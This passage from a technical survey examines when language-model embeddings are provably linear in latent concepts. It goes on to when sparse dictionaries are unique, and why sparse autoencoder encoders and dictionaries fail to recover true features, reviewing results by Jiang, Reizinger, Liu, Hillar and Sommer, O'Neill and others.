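After a context that settles gender as female, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax reaches zero only as the gap between logits goes to infinity, so training keeps pushing the vectors in the same way. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the embeddings of two contexts that settle only gender, as female and male respectively. The loss for all the word pairs $c$ is then

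$$\sum_c\Big[\exp(-\Delta_c^\top f_1)+\exp(\Delta_c^\top f_0)\Big].$$

With the embeddings fixed, each gradient step adds a multiple of $f_1$ to every $\Delta_c$ and subtracts a multiple of $f_0$. By a known result on classification, each $\Delta_c$ converges to the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on $f_1$ and $f_0$, so all the differences end up parallel, whatever their initial values.

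If the embeddings are trained too, the two spaces also align with each other. The simplest case has one embedding vector $u$, one unembedding difference $v$ and the loss $L=\exp(-u^\top v)$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta L\,v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\eta L\,u .$$

Each step multiplies $u+v$ by $1+\eta L$ and $u-v$ by $1-\eta L$. The loss can approach zero only if $u+v$ grows without limit, while $u-v$ never grows if the steps are small. Both vectors therefore turn towards their sum, and the cosine between them tends to 1. Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this result for many word pairs, assuming that all the vectors start orthogonal and equally long.

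This argument adds a training bias that the theorems about equal predictions do not include. Networks that make the same predictions can have different gradient steps, so training can favour some over others. In the solution it favours, a concept's probe and steering vector point in the same direction, and ordinary cosine similarities become meaningful.

Orthogonality follows from comparing contexts. If one context leaves both gender and royalty open, and another settles royalty as "royal", the odds of "queen" over "king" are the same in both. $\Delta_1$ is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the two contexts' embeddings. The pair "woman" and "man" gives the same result for contexts that rule royalty out. If the embedding and unembedding directions match, the gender direction is perpendicular to the royalty direction.

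Jiang and colleagues state this result for concepts that are unconnected in the dependency graph, but the argument works without that condition. Each token specifies every concept, so in any context that allows both words, the odds of "queen" over "king" are the ratio of their overall probabilities. This holds even if royalty and gender are correlated. It would explain why the directions in their simulations were nearly orthogonal regardless of the dependencies between the concepts.

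### From simulated concepts to LLaMA-2

The simulations used random dependency graphs with three to seven concepts and trained models with as many dimensions as concepts. The models were lookup tables with a free vector for every context and every combination of concepts, so a network's architecture cannot explain the results. Vectors representing differences in the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 within the unembeddings, within the embeddings and between the two.

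Real languages do not have a word for every combination of concepts. The alignment was weakest in the setting most like language, a simulation with 12 concepts from which the researchers removed some combinations. The average cosine was 0.90 within the unembeddings, 0.55 within the embeddings and 0.70 between them. The researchers suggest that the larger problem needed more training, or that the missing combinations added further zero probabilities.

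They also looked for alignment in LLaMA-2. The embedding differences between translated sentences were more similar to word-pair directions for the same or related languages than to directions for unrelated concepts. But they used absolute cosines, so this test cannot distinguish vectors that point the same way from those that point in opposite directions. A second test used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "too wide" and "too narrow". Matching embedding and unembedding differences had an average cosine of 0.042, compared with 0.011 for mismatched ones. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016.

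The embeddings and unembeddings are thus related, but far less closely than the theorem predicts for its limiting case. The bias also seems unreliable across models, since ordinary cosines did not reflect meaning in Gemma-2B. Gradient descent plausibly explains why language models show some parallelism, but not how much they show.

### Classifiers that invert their data

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, study ordinary classification of data generated from continuous latent variables. They give each class $c$ a unit vector $v_c$. Each example's latent vector $z$ lies on the unit sphere, clustered around its class's vector with density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,v_c^\top z)$. This is again the von Mises–Fisher distribution, and a larger $\kappa$ means tighter clusters. A continuous one-to-one function then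 turns $z$ into the observation $x$, such as an image. They prove that if a classifier reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, its representation $f(x)$ is a linear function of $z$.

The core of the proof is familiar. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of class $c$ over class $a$, and a perfect classifier with weights $w_c$ must reproduce them:

$$(w_c-w_a)^\top f(x)=\kappa\,(v_c-v_a)^\top z .$$

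This is the equation for two networks with equal predictions, with the true data-generating process in place of the second network. If the differences between class vectors span the latent space, and $f(x)$ has the same dimension as $z$, inverting a matrix gives $f(x)=Az$. The labels need not be meaningful, so the same argument covers a training method that gives every image its own label.

The theorem assumes that the class log-odds are linear in $z$, and this assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Suppose the quantities of interest were the cubes of the coordinates of $z$. They could generate exactly the same data, since cubing is reversible, but the representation would not be linear in them. The theorem identifies the variables in which the log-odds are linear, but it doesn't show that these are the variables that matter.

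In simulations with five latent dimensions and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the true latent variables. This fell to 82.1% with 20 dimensions, and to 65.5% with five dimensions and tighter clusters ($\kappa=50$). Both settings satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the drop must come from finite data or imperfect optimisation. Reizinger and colleagues suspect that samples crowd too closely around the cluster centres. Another likely cause is that tight clusters rarely overlap, so most classes are unlikely for any given sample, and cross-entropy is insensitive to unlikely classes.

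They also trained networks to name the object in an image, then tested whether linear readouts could recover other factors. On Shapes 3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the readout of object size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for a readout from raw pixels. On photographs of a robot arm's workspace, the correlation for vertical position was 0.71, compared with 0.44. On annotated ImageNet photographs, linear readouts recovered most factors better than chance, although they could recover "darker" and "brighter" even from untrained networks.

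The theorem does not explain the result for object size. In Shapes 3D, every shape occurs at every size, so size does not change the odds of any class, and a perfect classifier could discard it. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about text, where a model may drop any information about the past that does not affect the next-token probabilities. Trained networks evidently keep some of this information anyway, for reasons these theorems do not cover.

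### Embeddings as log posteriors

The third process is closer to text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts $c$ generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$, and that $x$ and $y$ are independent given $c$. The concepts may depend on one another and need not be recoverable from a token. Liu and colleagues argue that the embedding is approximately a linear function of the log posterior probabilities $\log p(c\mid x)$ of all combinations of concepts.

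Their derivation starts from an identity that holds for every possible combination $c$:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(y\mid c)-\log p(c\mid x,y).$$

Now average both sides over $p(c\mid y)$, and subtract the same equation for a reference token $y_0$. As before, $g_0(y)$ is the difference between the two unembeddings. The result is

$$f(x)^\top g_0(y)=\sum_c\big[p(c\mid y)-p(c\mid y_0)\big]\log p(c\mid x)+b_y-r_y(x),$$

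where $b_y$ does not depend on the context and $r_y(x)$ collects the averages of the last term. Under the diversity condition, inverting a matrix as before gives

$$f(x)=A\,\big[\log p(c\mid x)\big]_c+b-\text{error}.$$

The error vanishes if each of these tokens reveals all the concepts. For example, if "queen" and "king" each reveal all the concepts and differ only in gender, their log-odds equal the log posterior odds of the two concept combinations, plus a constant. In general, though, $p(y\mid x)$ is a sum over combinations, and its logarithm is not the sum of the terms' logarithms. Suppose there are two words, and the first appears 80% of the time when a concept is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. If the context makes the concept 90% likely, the concept's log-odds are 2.2 and the first word's are 1.05. At 99.9%, they are 6.9 and 1.38. The first word's log-odds level off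 while the concept's keep growing, so one cannot be a linear function of the other.

To control the error, Liu and colleagues require that the context and next token together nearly determine the concepts, and that $p(c\mid y)$ changes little between the tokens used in the proof. They also require that $\log p(c\mid x,y)$ and $\log p(c\mid x,y_0)$ differ by at most $\delta$ for every $c$. This last condition is more restrictive than it looks. By Bayes' rule,

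$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x,y)}{p(c\mid x,y_0)}=\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p(y_0\mid c)}-\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the context, so if the left side never exceeds $\delta$ in size, the log-odds of the two tokens can differ by at most $2\delta$ between any two contexts. The theorem takes $\delta$ to zero, which makes these log-odds constant. Since the chosen tokens span the space, the embedding also becomes constant for fixed unembeddings. The approximation therefore holds in a limit where the embedding no longer varies with context. This leaves an exact equation with an error term, and only measurements could show whether the error is small compared with the variation in real embeddings.

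Their main test on language models used the 27 word-pair concepts from the LLaMA-2 experiments. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the paired representations and trained a linear classifier. In LLaMA, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 models, each classifier's weights aligned well with the average difference for its own concept and much less with those for other concepts. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit any other account in which concepts have consistent directions, because the test does not involve the posteriors.

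### What the theory implies for sparse autoencoders

If activations are mixtures of log posteriors, a sparse autoencoder feature that isolates one concept should follow that concept's log posterior. To test this, Liu and colleagues estimated the posterior with a supervised classifier and looked for the feature whose exponential correlated best with that estimate. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the last layers of three Pythia models, and the average correlation was below 0.8 in every case. Choosing the best of many features on small sets of word pairs tends to inflate the correlation, so chance probably doesn't explain the shortfall. However, the test depends on the accuracy of the classifiers, which were trained on the same few word pairs.

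*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and criticises the design of sparse autoencoders. A concept that is certainly present has a log posterior of 0, while one that is almost certainly absent has a large negative value. A penalty that pushes features towards zero therefore pushes them towards the value for "present". The paper proposes applying the penalty to the probabilities instead of their logarithms. This method relies on a version of the theorem with a separate log posterior for each concept, which holds only if the context alone nearly determines all the concepts. In the two-word example, the linear relation breaks down under that condition. Even with an exact linear mixture, separating the concepts would still require further assumptions, such as sparsity.

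### Do the assumptions fit text?

| | Latent variables | Key assumption | What the network recovers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Binary concepts | Each token specifies every concept | Parallel differences for each concept | Cosines of 0.97 or more in simulations, weak alignment in LLaMA-2 |
| Reizinger and colleagues | Points on a sphere | Each class forms a cluster of the same shape | The latent variables, up to a linear map | Up to 99.8% of variance in simulations, many factors readable from images |
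| Liu and colleagues | Discrete concepts | Context and next token are related only through the concepts | A linear mixture of log posteriors, with an error | Classifiers that match concept directions in language models |

If every combination of binary concepts needs its own token, LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can represent only 14 concepts, since 15 would need 32,768. The model of Jiang and colleagues also doesn't allow for partial evidence. In their model, a context either settles gender or leaves the odds of "queen" over "king" unchanged. But a context such as "Wearing a long dress, the ruler of the kingdom was a" would make "queen" more likely without ruling out "king".

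If the data-generating process of Reizinger and colleagues were applied to next tokens, each token would be a class and its possible contexts would form a cluster. All clusters would have the same spread, but "the" follows a far wider range of contexts than "Angeles" does. Word frequencies also differ enormously, although adding a constant to each token's logit could account for that.

The process of Liu and colleagues fits text most easily because it places so few constraints on the concepts. One could define $c$ as the next token. Context and next token would then be independent given $c$, the error would vanish, and the theorem would reduce to the claim that embeddings are linearly related to the log-probabilities of next tokens, which is true of every softmax model with diverse unembeddings. The theorem therefore does not distinguish concepts that people would recognise from other latent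 variables that generate the same text. One also could not read all the posteriors off an embedding, because 27 binary concepts have 134 million combinations and the embedding has a few thousand coordinates.

None of the three papers establishes ground-truth identifiability for a language model. They show that several simple processes would lead to linear representations. This makes linearity less surprising, but it also means we cannot infer from linearity alone which process produced the text.

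### How linear representations develop during training

The argument from gradient descent describes the end of an idealised training run. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive the whole course of training for a simple linear network. Their data have two concepts, shape and colour. The alignment $\alpha$ is the cosine between the square–circle difference among red objects and the same difference among blue ones. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and let $\nu_y$ be the same ratio for the targets. Training ends at

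$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}} .$$

The alignment is perfect if the targets contain no interaction, but only 0.67 with $\nu_x=0.4$ and $\nu_y=0.1$. When the initial weights are small, the alignment rises close to 1, can stay there for a long time, and then falls to its final value. Imperfect alignment may therefore result from the data and persist after training has converged.

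These solutions assume squared error and an output layer that is always optimal, so they do not transfer directly to language models. Yang and colleagues note, however, that next-token targets can have a considerable $\nu_y$, because each target is one token sampled from a distribution. They also predict that nonlinearities weaken alignment. When they removed the nonlinearity from one block of Google's Gemma 4, alignment improved for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, and linear probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average.

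In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used saved checkpoints of Pythia language models to study when concepts appear during training. They measured how strongly the gradients of the loss concentrate on the directions that a probe uses for a concept, compared with a probe for random labels. For 11 of 12 concepts in a 410-million-parameter model, and 9 of 12 in a larger one, this concentration first peaked before the probe's performance rose most steeply. This order suggests that training on next-token prediction helps form the linear representation. However, some concepts had several peaks, and counting only the earliest makes that order easier to find.

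The two sides of the last layer, the embeddings and the unembeddings, do not develop together. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that Pythia's unembeddings reorganise between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. At that stage, linear probes can already find information in the embeddings that the model's outputs do not yet reflect. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are", but combining the same embedding with the final unembeddings reverses the order. Under the gradient argument, the two sides should still align eventually if they learn at different speeds, because dividing each vector by the square root of its learning rate restores the symmetric equations. But in an early checkpoint, a concept may have a clear direction in the embeddings before it has a matching one in the unembeddings.

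## When does sparsity single out one dictionary of features?

Even if a network's embeddings are a linear function of the concepts, or latent variables, behind a text, an unknown matrix still mixes them. Klindt and colleagues proposed a three-step argument for separating them. First, a trained network recovers the latent variables up to a linear map. Second, sparse coding undoes this map, because only a few latent variables are active in each input. Third, interpretability tests check the result, because nobody knows the true latent variables.

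An image model illustrates the first step. Adding its vectors for an elephant and a pink ball gives a vector close to the one for a picture of both. In ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant for the network's vectors but not for the raw pixels. However, the sum of the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" does not show which colour goes with which shape.

The third step assumes that a true latent variable is easier to interpret than a mixture. Under that assumption, we have reason to doubt that a feature responding to both elephants and balls is a true latent variable. But "queen" combines royalty and gender, and people understand it as easily as its parts, so we can't use interpretability alone to choose between a dictionary with an atom for "queen" and one with atoms for "royal" and "female".

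### More latent variables than dimensions

The first two steps are inconsistent as they stand, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The first step comes from a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues that requires as many dimensions as latent variables, and superposition violates this condition.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) try to repair it. Suppose $n$ latent variables $z$ determine the label probabilities through $p(y\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wz)$, and let $r$ be the rank of $W$ after subtracting its average row. They prove that a network with at least $r$ dimensions and the lowest possible loss represents $z$ linearly, apart from components that don't affect its predictions. With fewer than $r$ dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In simulations with $r=8$, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at two, four and six dimensions, and both were almost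 perfect at eight and ten.

Superposition is compatible with the linear result if $r$ is smaller than $n$. For example, 1,000 concepts might affect the next token only through 100 weighted sums. A network with 100 dimensions could then predict perfectly. Its representation would also determine all 1,000 concepts if few enough were active at once and different sparse combinations always gave different weighted sums.

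This repair assumes that the compression happens in the data. Elhage and colleagues instead attributed it to a network too small to represent all the features that matter, and the linear guarantee does not cover that case. The proof of nonlinearity doesn't settle it either, because it assumes that the latent variables fill a region of $n$-dimensional space, and exactly sparse variables do not.

Even in the favourable case, a researcher sees only the mixed vectors and must learn the mixing matrix as well as the latent variables. When Zhou and Klindt trained a sparse regression method on the true latent variables, it recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which did not have the true latent variables to learn from, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one latent variable was active and a lower correlation when more were active.

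### How dictionary learning differs from ICA

| Method | Main assumption | Number of latent variables |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | Sources are independent and not Gaussian | Usually no more than the measurements |
| Dictionary learning | Few atoms are active in each data point | Often many more than the measurements |
| Causal representation learning | Latent variables may cause one another, and the model is restricted or the data come from several conditions | Usually far fewer than the measurements |

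Suppose all the data lie on three lines through the origin of a plane, because there are three sources and only one is active at a time. ICA with two components can align with only two of the lines, but a dictionary of three atoms can describe all three. Dictionary learning works even when the sources are dependent, as long as they occur in enough different combinations. ICA can separate sources that aren't sparse, such as uniformly distributed ones.

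Causal representation learning sometimes uses sparsity to restrict which measurements a latent variable affects, whereas a sparse code restricts how many latent variables are active in one data point. For example, Moran and Aragam describe models in which each latent variable has at least two "anchor features", measurements that depend on it alone. Anchors are plausible for genes and biological processes, but there is no obvious reason why single coordinates in a language model should depend on only one concept.

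Klindt and colleagues describe the ICA and sparse-coding studies of word vectors from 2003 and 2015, as well as a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues used a non-negative sparse method. That method scored 92% on an interpretability test, compared with 46% for singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues trained an autoencoder on word vectors and fixed the number of active units, much as TopK SAEs do now.

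In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used ICA as a baseline for some of the first SAEs trained on language models. Standard ICA returns at most as many components as the activations have dimensions, so the two methods differ in dictionary size as well as in the assumption behind the dictionary.

### Spark, coherence and restricted isometry

Take a dictionary $D$ of $n$ atoms in $d$ dimensions, and call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if different $k$-sparse codes always produce different data points:

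$$Dz=Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z=z' \quad\text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z,z'.$$

The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has up to $2k$ nonzero entries, so the condition means that every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent. The "spark" is the size of the smallest dependent set. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, any two of the five directions are independent but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. A single active feature is therefore identifiable, but two active features are not, because several pairs of directions can produce the same point, even with only positive weights.

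An overcomplete dictionary can satisfy the condition only if $2k\le d$. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) explain in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix satisfies it in that case. However, checking whether a particular matrix does is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Coherence is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between two different atoms. If

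$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1},$$

the spark condition holds. To see why, take any $2k$ atoms of length one and tabulate their dot products. The diagonal entries are 1, and the other entries in each row add up to less than 1 in absolute value, so the table is an invertible matrix and the atoms are independent.

This test is too strict for typical SAEs. With 80 active features, it requires a coherence below 0.0063. But any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the size of Pythia-160M's activations, must include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, so even the best possible arrangement could pass only for $k\le14$. A dictionary that fails the test may still satisfy the spark condition.

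The restricted isometry property adds a safety margin. It requires, for some $\delta<1$ and every $2k$-sparse vector $v$,

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2\le\|Dv\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|v\|^2 .$$

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use only the lower bound, $\|Dv\|\ge\gamma\|v\|$. If two codes produce data points within $\epsilon$ of each other, the codes differ by at most $\epsilon/\gamma$. The spark condition ensures only that $\gamma$ is positive. Two nearly parallel atoms satisfy it for $k=1$, but with a little noise one can be mistaken for the other.

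### A uniqueness theorem and its sample count

These conditions make the code unique once the dictionary is known. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparsity can also determine the dictionary. There is a set of

$$N=k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

There are sets of $k$-sparse codes such that, for any dictionary satisfying the spark condition, the resulting data have only one exact $k$-sparse decomposition into $n$ atoms, up to the order and scale of the atoms. This uniqueness holds even if alternative dictionaries are allowed to violate the spark condition.

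The proof considers all $\binom nk$ combinations of $k$ atoms. For each combination, it uses $k\binom nk$ data points, any $k$ of which span the same subspace as the atoms in that combination. A rival dictionary also has $\binom nk$ combinations, so at least $k$ of these points must use the same rival combination. The rival atoms in that combination must then span the same subspace. Repeating this for every combination matches all the subspaces, and their intersections identify individual atoms. With $k=2$, for example, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in the line of atom 1.

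For 16 atoms with three active, there are 560 possible combinations, and the theorem requires $3\times560^2=940{,}800$ data points. For 16,384 atoms with 80 active, there are about $10^{218}$ combinations, and the theorem requires about $10^{438}$ data points. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applied the theorem to TopK SAEs and trained SAEs of this width on 500 million tokens.

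This number of points is sufficient but not necessary. It has to work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition and against every possible rival dictionary. For a fixed dictionary and randomly drawn weights, Hillar and Sommer need only $k+1$ points per combination, which is 2,240 points in the small case and still about $10^{220}$ in the large one.

Song and colleagues tested the small case with 50,000 data points in eight dimensions. A TopK SAE recovered the true atoms with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary SAE. The sample was far below the theoretical requirement but 22 times the count for random weights. When the combinations are random too, Hillar and Sommer's formula guarantees uniqueness at this sample size with a probability of about 95%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether uniqueness survives when most combinations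 never occur, as in text.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training encourages the theorem's conditions because it fixes the number of active features and reduces the reconstruction error. They also prove that the spark condition holds if the encoder recovers every sparse code from its decoded output. But SAEs trained on language models leave some error, and no real corpus covers the required combinations of features, so the theorem does not establish whether their dictionaries are unique. Even when a dictionary is unique, the theorem does not show that an algorithm would find it.

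### Which combinations have to occur?

Garfinkle and Hillar showed that the data can omit some combinations if each atom is the only one common to all the combinations that include it, and every atom appears in the same number of combinations. For example, if 16 atoms are arranged in a four-by-four grid and the only combinations are the four rows and four columns, each atom is the only one shared by its row and column. Their theorem requires 43,688 data points for these eight combinations, while Hillar and Sommer's count for 16 atoms with four active is over 13 million.

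The theorem also allows noise, and the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. It also covers dictionaries that are slightly too large. If someone fits 20 atoms to the grid example, at least 12 of the original 16 are still recoverable, given enough data. But the number of data points it requires per combination still grows with $\binom nk$, because a rival dictionary might fit similar points with different atoms. In simulations with few combinations, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of the theoretical count was usually enough. The minimum number needed is unknown.

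Hierarchies violate the condition on combinations. Every text about a labrador is also about a dog, so all the combinations that include "labrador" have "dog" in common as well. The resulting ambiguity is real. If the atoms $a_{\text{dog}}$ and $a_{\text{lab}}$ have activations $z_{\text{dog}}$ and $z_{\text{lab}}$, then for any $\lambda\ge0$,

$$z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}}+z_{\text{lab}}\,a_{\text{lab}}=(z_{\text{dog}}+\lambda z_{\text{lab}})\,a_{\text{dog}}+z_{\text{lab}}\,(a_{\text{lab}}-\lambda a_{\text{dog}}).$$

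Peng and colleagues use this identity to show that the texts on which each feature is active can be identifiable even though the direction for "labrador" is not.

### Optimal dictionaries for data that were never sparse

All these theorems assume that a sparse dictionary generated the data. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops this assumption and asks what properties a dictionary must have if it minimises the usual sum of reconstruction error and total activation. His analysis assumes the best possible codes, which an SAE's encoder may not be able to produce.

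An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have orthogonal atoms of length one, and a labrador text is the sum of the two. Using both atoms gives a total activation of 2. A single atom pointing along the sum reduces this to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the optimum has one atom for labradors and another for other dogs. This explains both feature splitting and feature absorption in SAEs. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger SAE. In feature absorption, a broad feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on words that have a more specific feature.

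Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. He found no violations among 3,700 features (about 14 million ordered pairs) on the kind of text used for training, but he did find some when he applied the same SAE to French, German or computer code. The training objective removes parent–child pairs, so their absence from an SAE is no evidence that the network lacks hierarchies.

The dictionary's width also matters. If there are enough atoms, one atom that points straight at a data point can always replace two that are active together. In the limit, the dictionary has one atom for every direction in which data lie, measured from a central point. A wide enough dictionary therefore lists the data's directions rather than a set of reusable concepts.

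Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from stronger assumptions. They assume that a true sparse dictionary exists and that every combination of its atoms occurs with sufficiently varied weights. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly can use fewer atoms per input, and one with fewer atoms in total must use at least twice as many on some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary with too few atoms still recovers the most common true atoms, provided it has the right sparsity and nearly optimal error and satisfies a lower restricted isometry bound.

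To test this, they trained SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 features. This is weaker evidence for true atoms than it seems, since the leading principal components of any dataset also stay the same when one adds more components. In a second, more informative test, the training data came from different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a match, compared with at most 15% of principal components, and usually almost none.

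Peng and colleagues also predict that large SAEs recover parents and children together, which Dorrell's result seems to rule out. But Dorrell's objective penalises total activation, so the single labrador atom has a lower penalty. Peng and colleagues instead fix the number of active atoms, so using two atoms rather than one adds no penalty as long as both fit within the limit. In their experiments, a feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then recovered at larger sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active atoms. An apparent property of the network's concepts can thus depend on how the researcher enforces sparsity.

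### When single neurons match latent variables

Sometimes no dictionary is necessary, because the neurons themselves correspond to latent variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that this happens under much narrower conditions. The latent variables must be non-negative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed. The network must have exactly as many neurons as latent variables, non-negative activations, and a bias toward low total energy at a fixed variance.

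The reason is short. By the linear result, the activations are $Az$. They can be non-negative for every non-negative $z$ only if all entries of $A$ are non-negative. Let $a_i$ be the columns of $A$. Within a class, the average energy is

$$\mathbb E\|Az\|^2=2\sum_i\|a_i\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i)+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i^\top a_j\,\mathbb E[z_i]\,\mathbb E[z_j].$$

The first term is twice the total variance, which is fixed. The second cannot be negative, so the energy is lowest when all the columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no neuron responds to more than one latent variable. If there are as many neurons as latent variables, every neuron must then respond to exactly one.

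In simulations, neurons lined up with latent variables only when the data were sparse and both the data and the network's output were non-negative. The alignment was much worse when the latent variables could be negative.

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem indirectly on real networks by checking whether more interpretable neurons have closer counterparts in other networks. They did in all 12 comparisons between image models and, more weakly, in three language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Neurons that respond to common, distinctive inputs might be easier to interpret and to match, whether or not they correspond to true latent variables. Because the theorem requires as many neurons as latent variables, it cannot explain single-concept neurons in a network that relies on superposition.

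## Can a sparse autoencoder find the features that the theory says are unique?

Even if only one sparse dictionary fits the data, an SAE may fail to find it. Its encoder may be unable to compute the right codes even with the right dictionary. Training may also converge to a wrong dictionary, and sometimes a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one.

### What one pass through an encoder cannot compute

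Classical sparse coding takes each data point separately and searches for the code that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

Searching for the best code for each input takes many steps. An SAE instead learns one encoder, a matrix multiplication followed by ReLU or TopK, and applies it to every input. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is how much less accurate the encoder's codes are than the best ones.

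Suppose three atoms of length one lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and codes must be non-negative. Every point then lies between two neighbouring atoms, so it has exactly one code with at most two active atoms. For one point, that code is (0.4, 0.2, 0). The atoms have a cosine of −0.5, so an encoder that uses them as its weights computes 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the first atom, 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for the second and −0.3 for the third. After the ReLU, the code is (0.3, 0, 0), which wrongly leaves out the second atom.

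O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that no choice of weights gives the right code for every sparse input. A short version of the argument uses the matrix $G=W_{\text{enc}}D$, whose entry $G_{ij}$ is the amount that one unit of latent variable $j$ adds to the encoder's score for feature $i$. If latent variables $i$ and $j$ are active with strengths $z_i$ and $z_j$, the correct score for feature $i$ is

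$$G_{ii}z_i+G_{ij}z_j=z_i .$$

This can hold for all strengths only if $G_{ii}=1$ and $G_{ij}=0$. If every pair of features can occur together, $G$ must be the $n\times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But $G$ passes through the $d$-dimensional activation space, so its rank is at most $d$, which is less than $n$ under superposition. A bias doesn't help, because the same equation would force it to be zero. TopK doesn't help either, because it leaves the scores of active features unchanged.

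The theorem applies even where compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that a search would succeed. With suitably random atoms, the number of dimensions required grows only in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of latent variables and $k$ is the number active. For a million latent variables with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 920 dimensions, compared with about 20,000 for a linear readout, ignoring constant factors in both cases.

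However, the theorem requires exact values for every combination of latent variables, and an encoder that fails this test could still be nearly right on most inputs. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) shows that if a ReLU layer's weights are close enough to the true atoms, the layer identifies with high probability which atoms are active. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured experimentally.

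### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

O'Neill and colleagues simulated 16 latent variables, three of them active at a time, in eight dimensions. They compared the SAE's encoder with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have at least one extra hidden layer. When both could train on the true codes, the correlation with those codes was about 0.1 higher for an MLP with 1,024 hidden units than for the SAE. When the methods had only the true dictionary, MLPs were nearly 10% better than the SAE, and a search that started from the SAE's codes did best.

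The MLPs needed fewer training steps, but each step took more computation. They overtook the SAE's final accuracy after about the same total computation whatever their width, roughly $3\times10^{14}$ operations in a larger test with 1,000 latent variables. The search needs no training when the dictionary is known, but it has to run again for every input.

When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, searching for codes with the SAE's learned dictionary no longer clearly improved on its encoder. Full sparse coding, which alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary, produced codes more than 10% better and a dictionary about 10% better. It used about as much computation as an MLP with 256 hidden units.

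This suggests that the dictionary is the larger problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the idea with up to 10,000 latent variables. A search with the true dictionary gave codes with a correlation of at least 0.95 at every size. A search with an SAE's dictionary was hardly better than the SAE itself, because many of the atoms pointed in the wrong directions. More data didn't solve the problem for SAEs. It did help classical dictionary learning, which reached a correlation of 0.98 for 100 latent variables with 1,000 data points, but only about 0.3 for 10,000 latent variables.

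An SAE can learn a good dictionary even when its encoder is imperfect. The TopK SAE in Song and colleagues' small simulation recovered the atoms in a problem the same size as O'Neill's, but it had about 50 times as much data. Nobody has shown comparable recovery at the scale of a language model.

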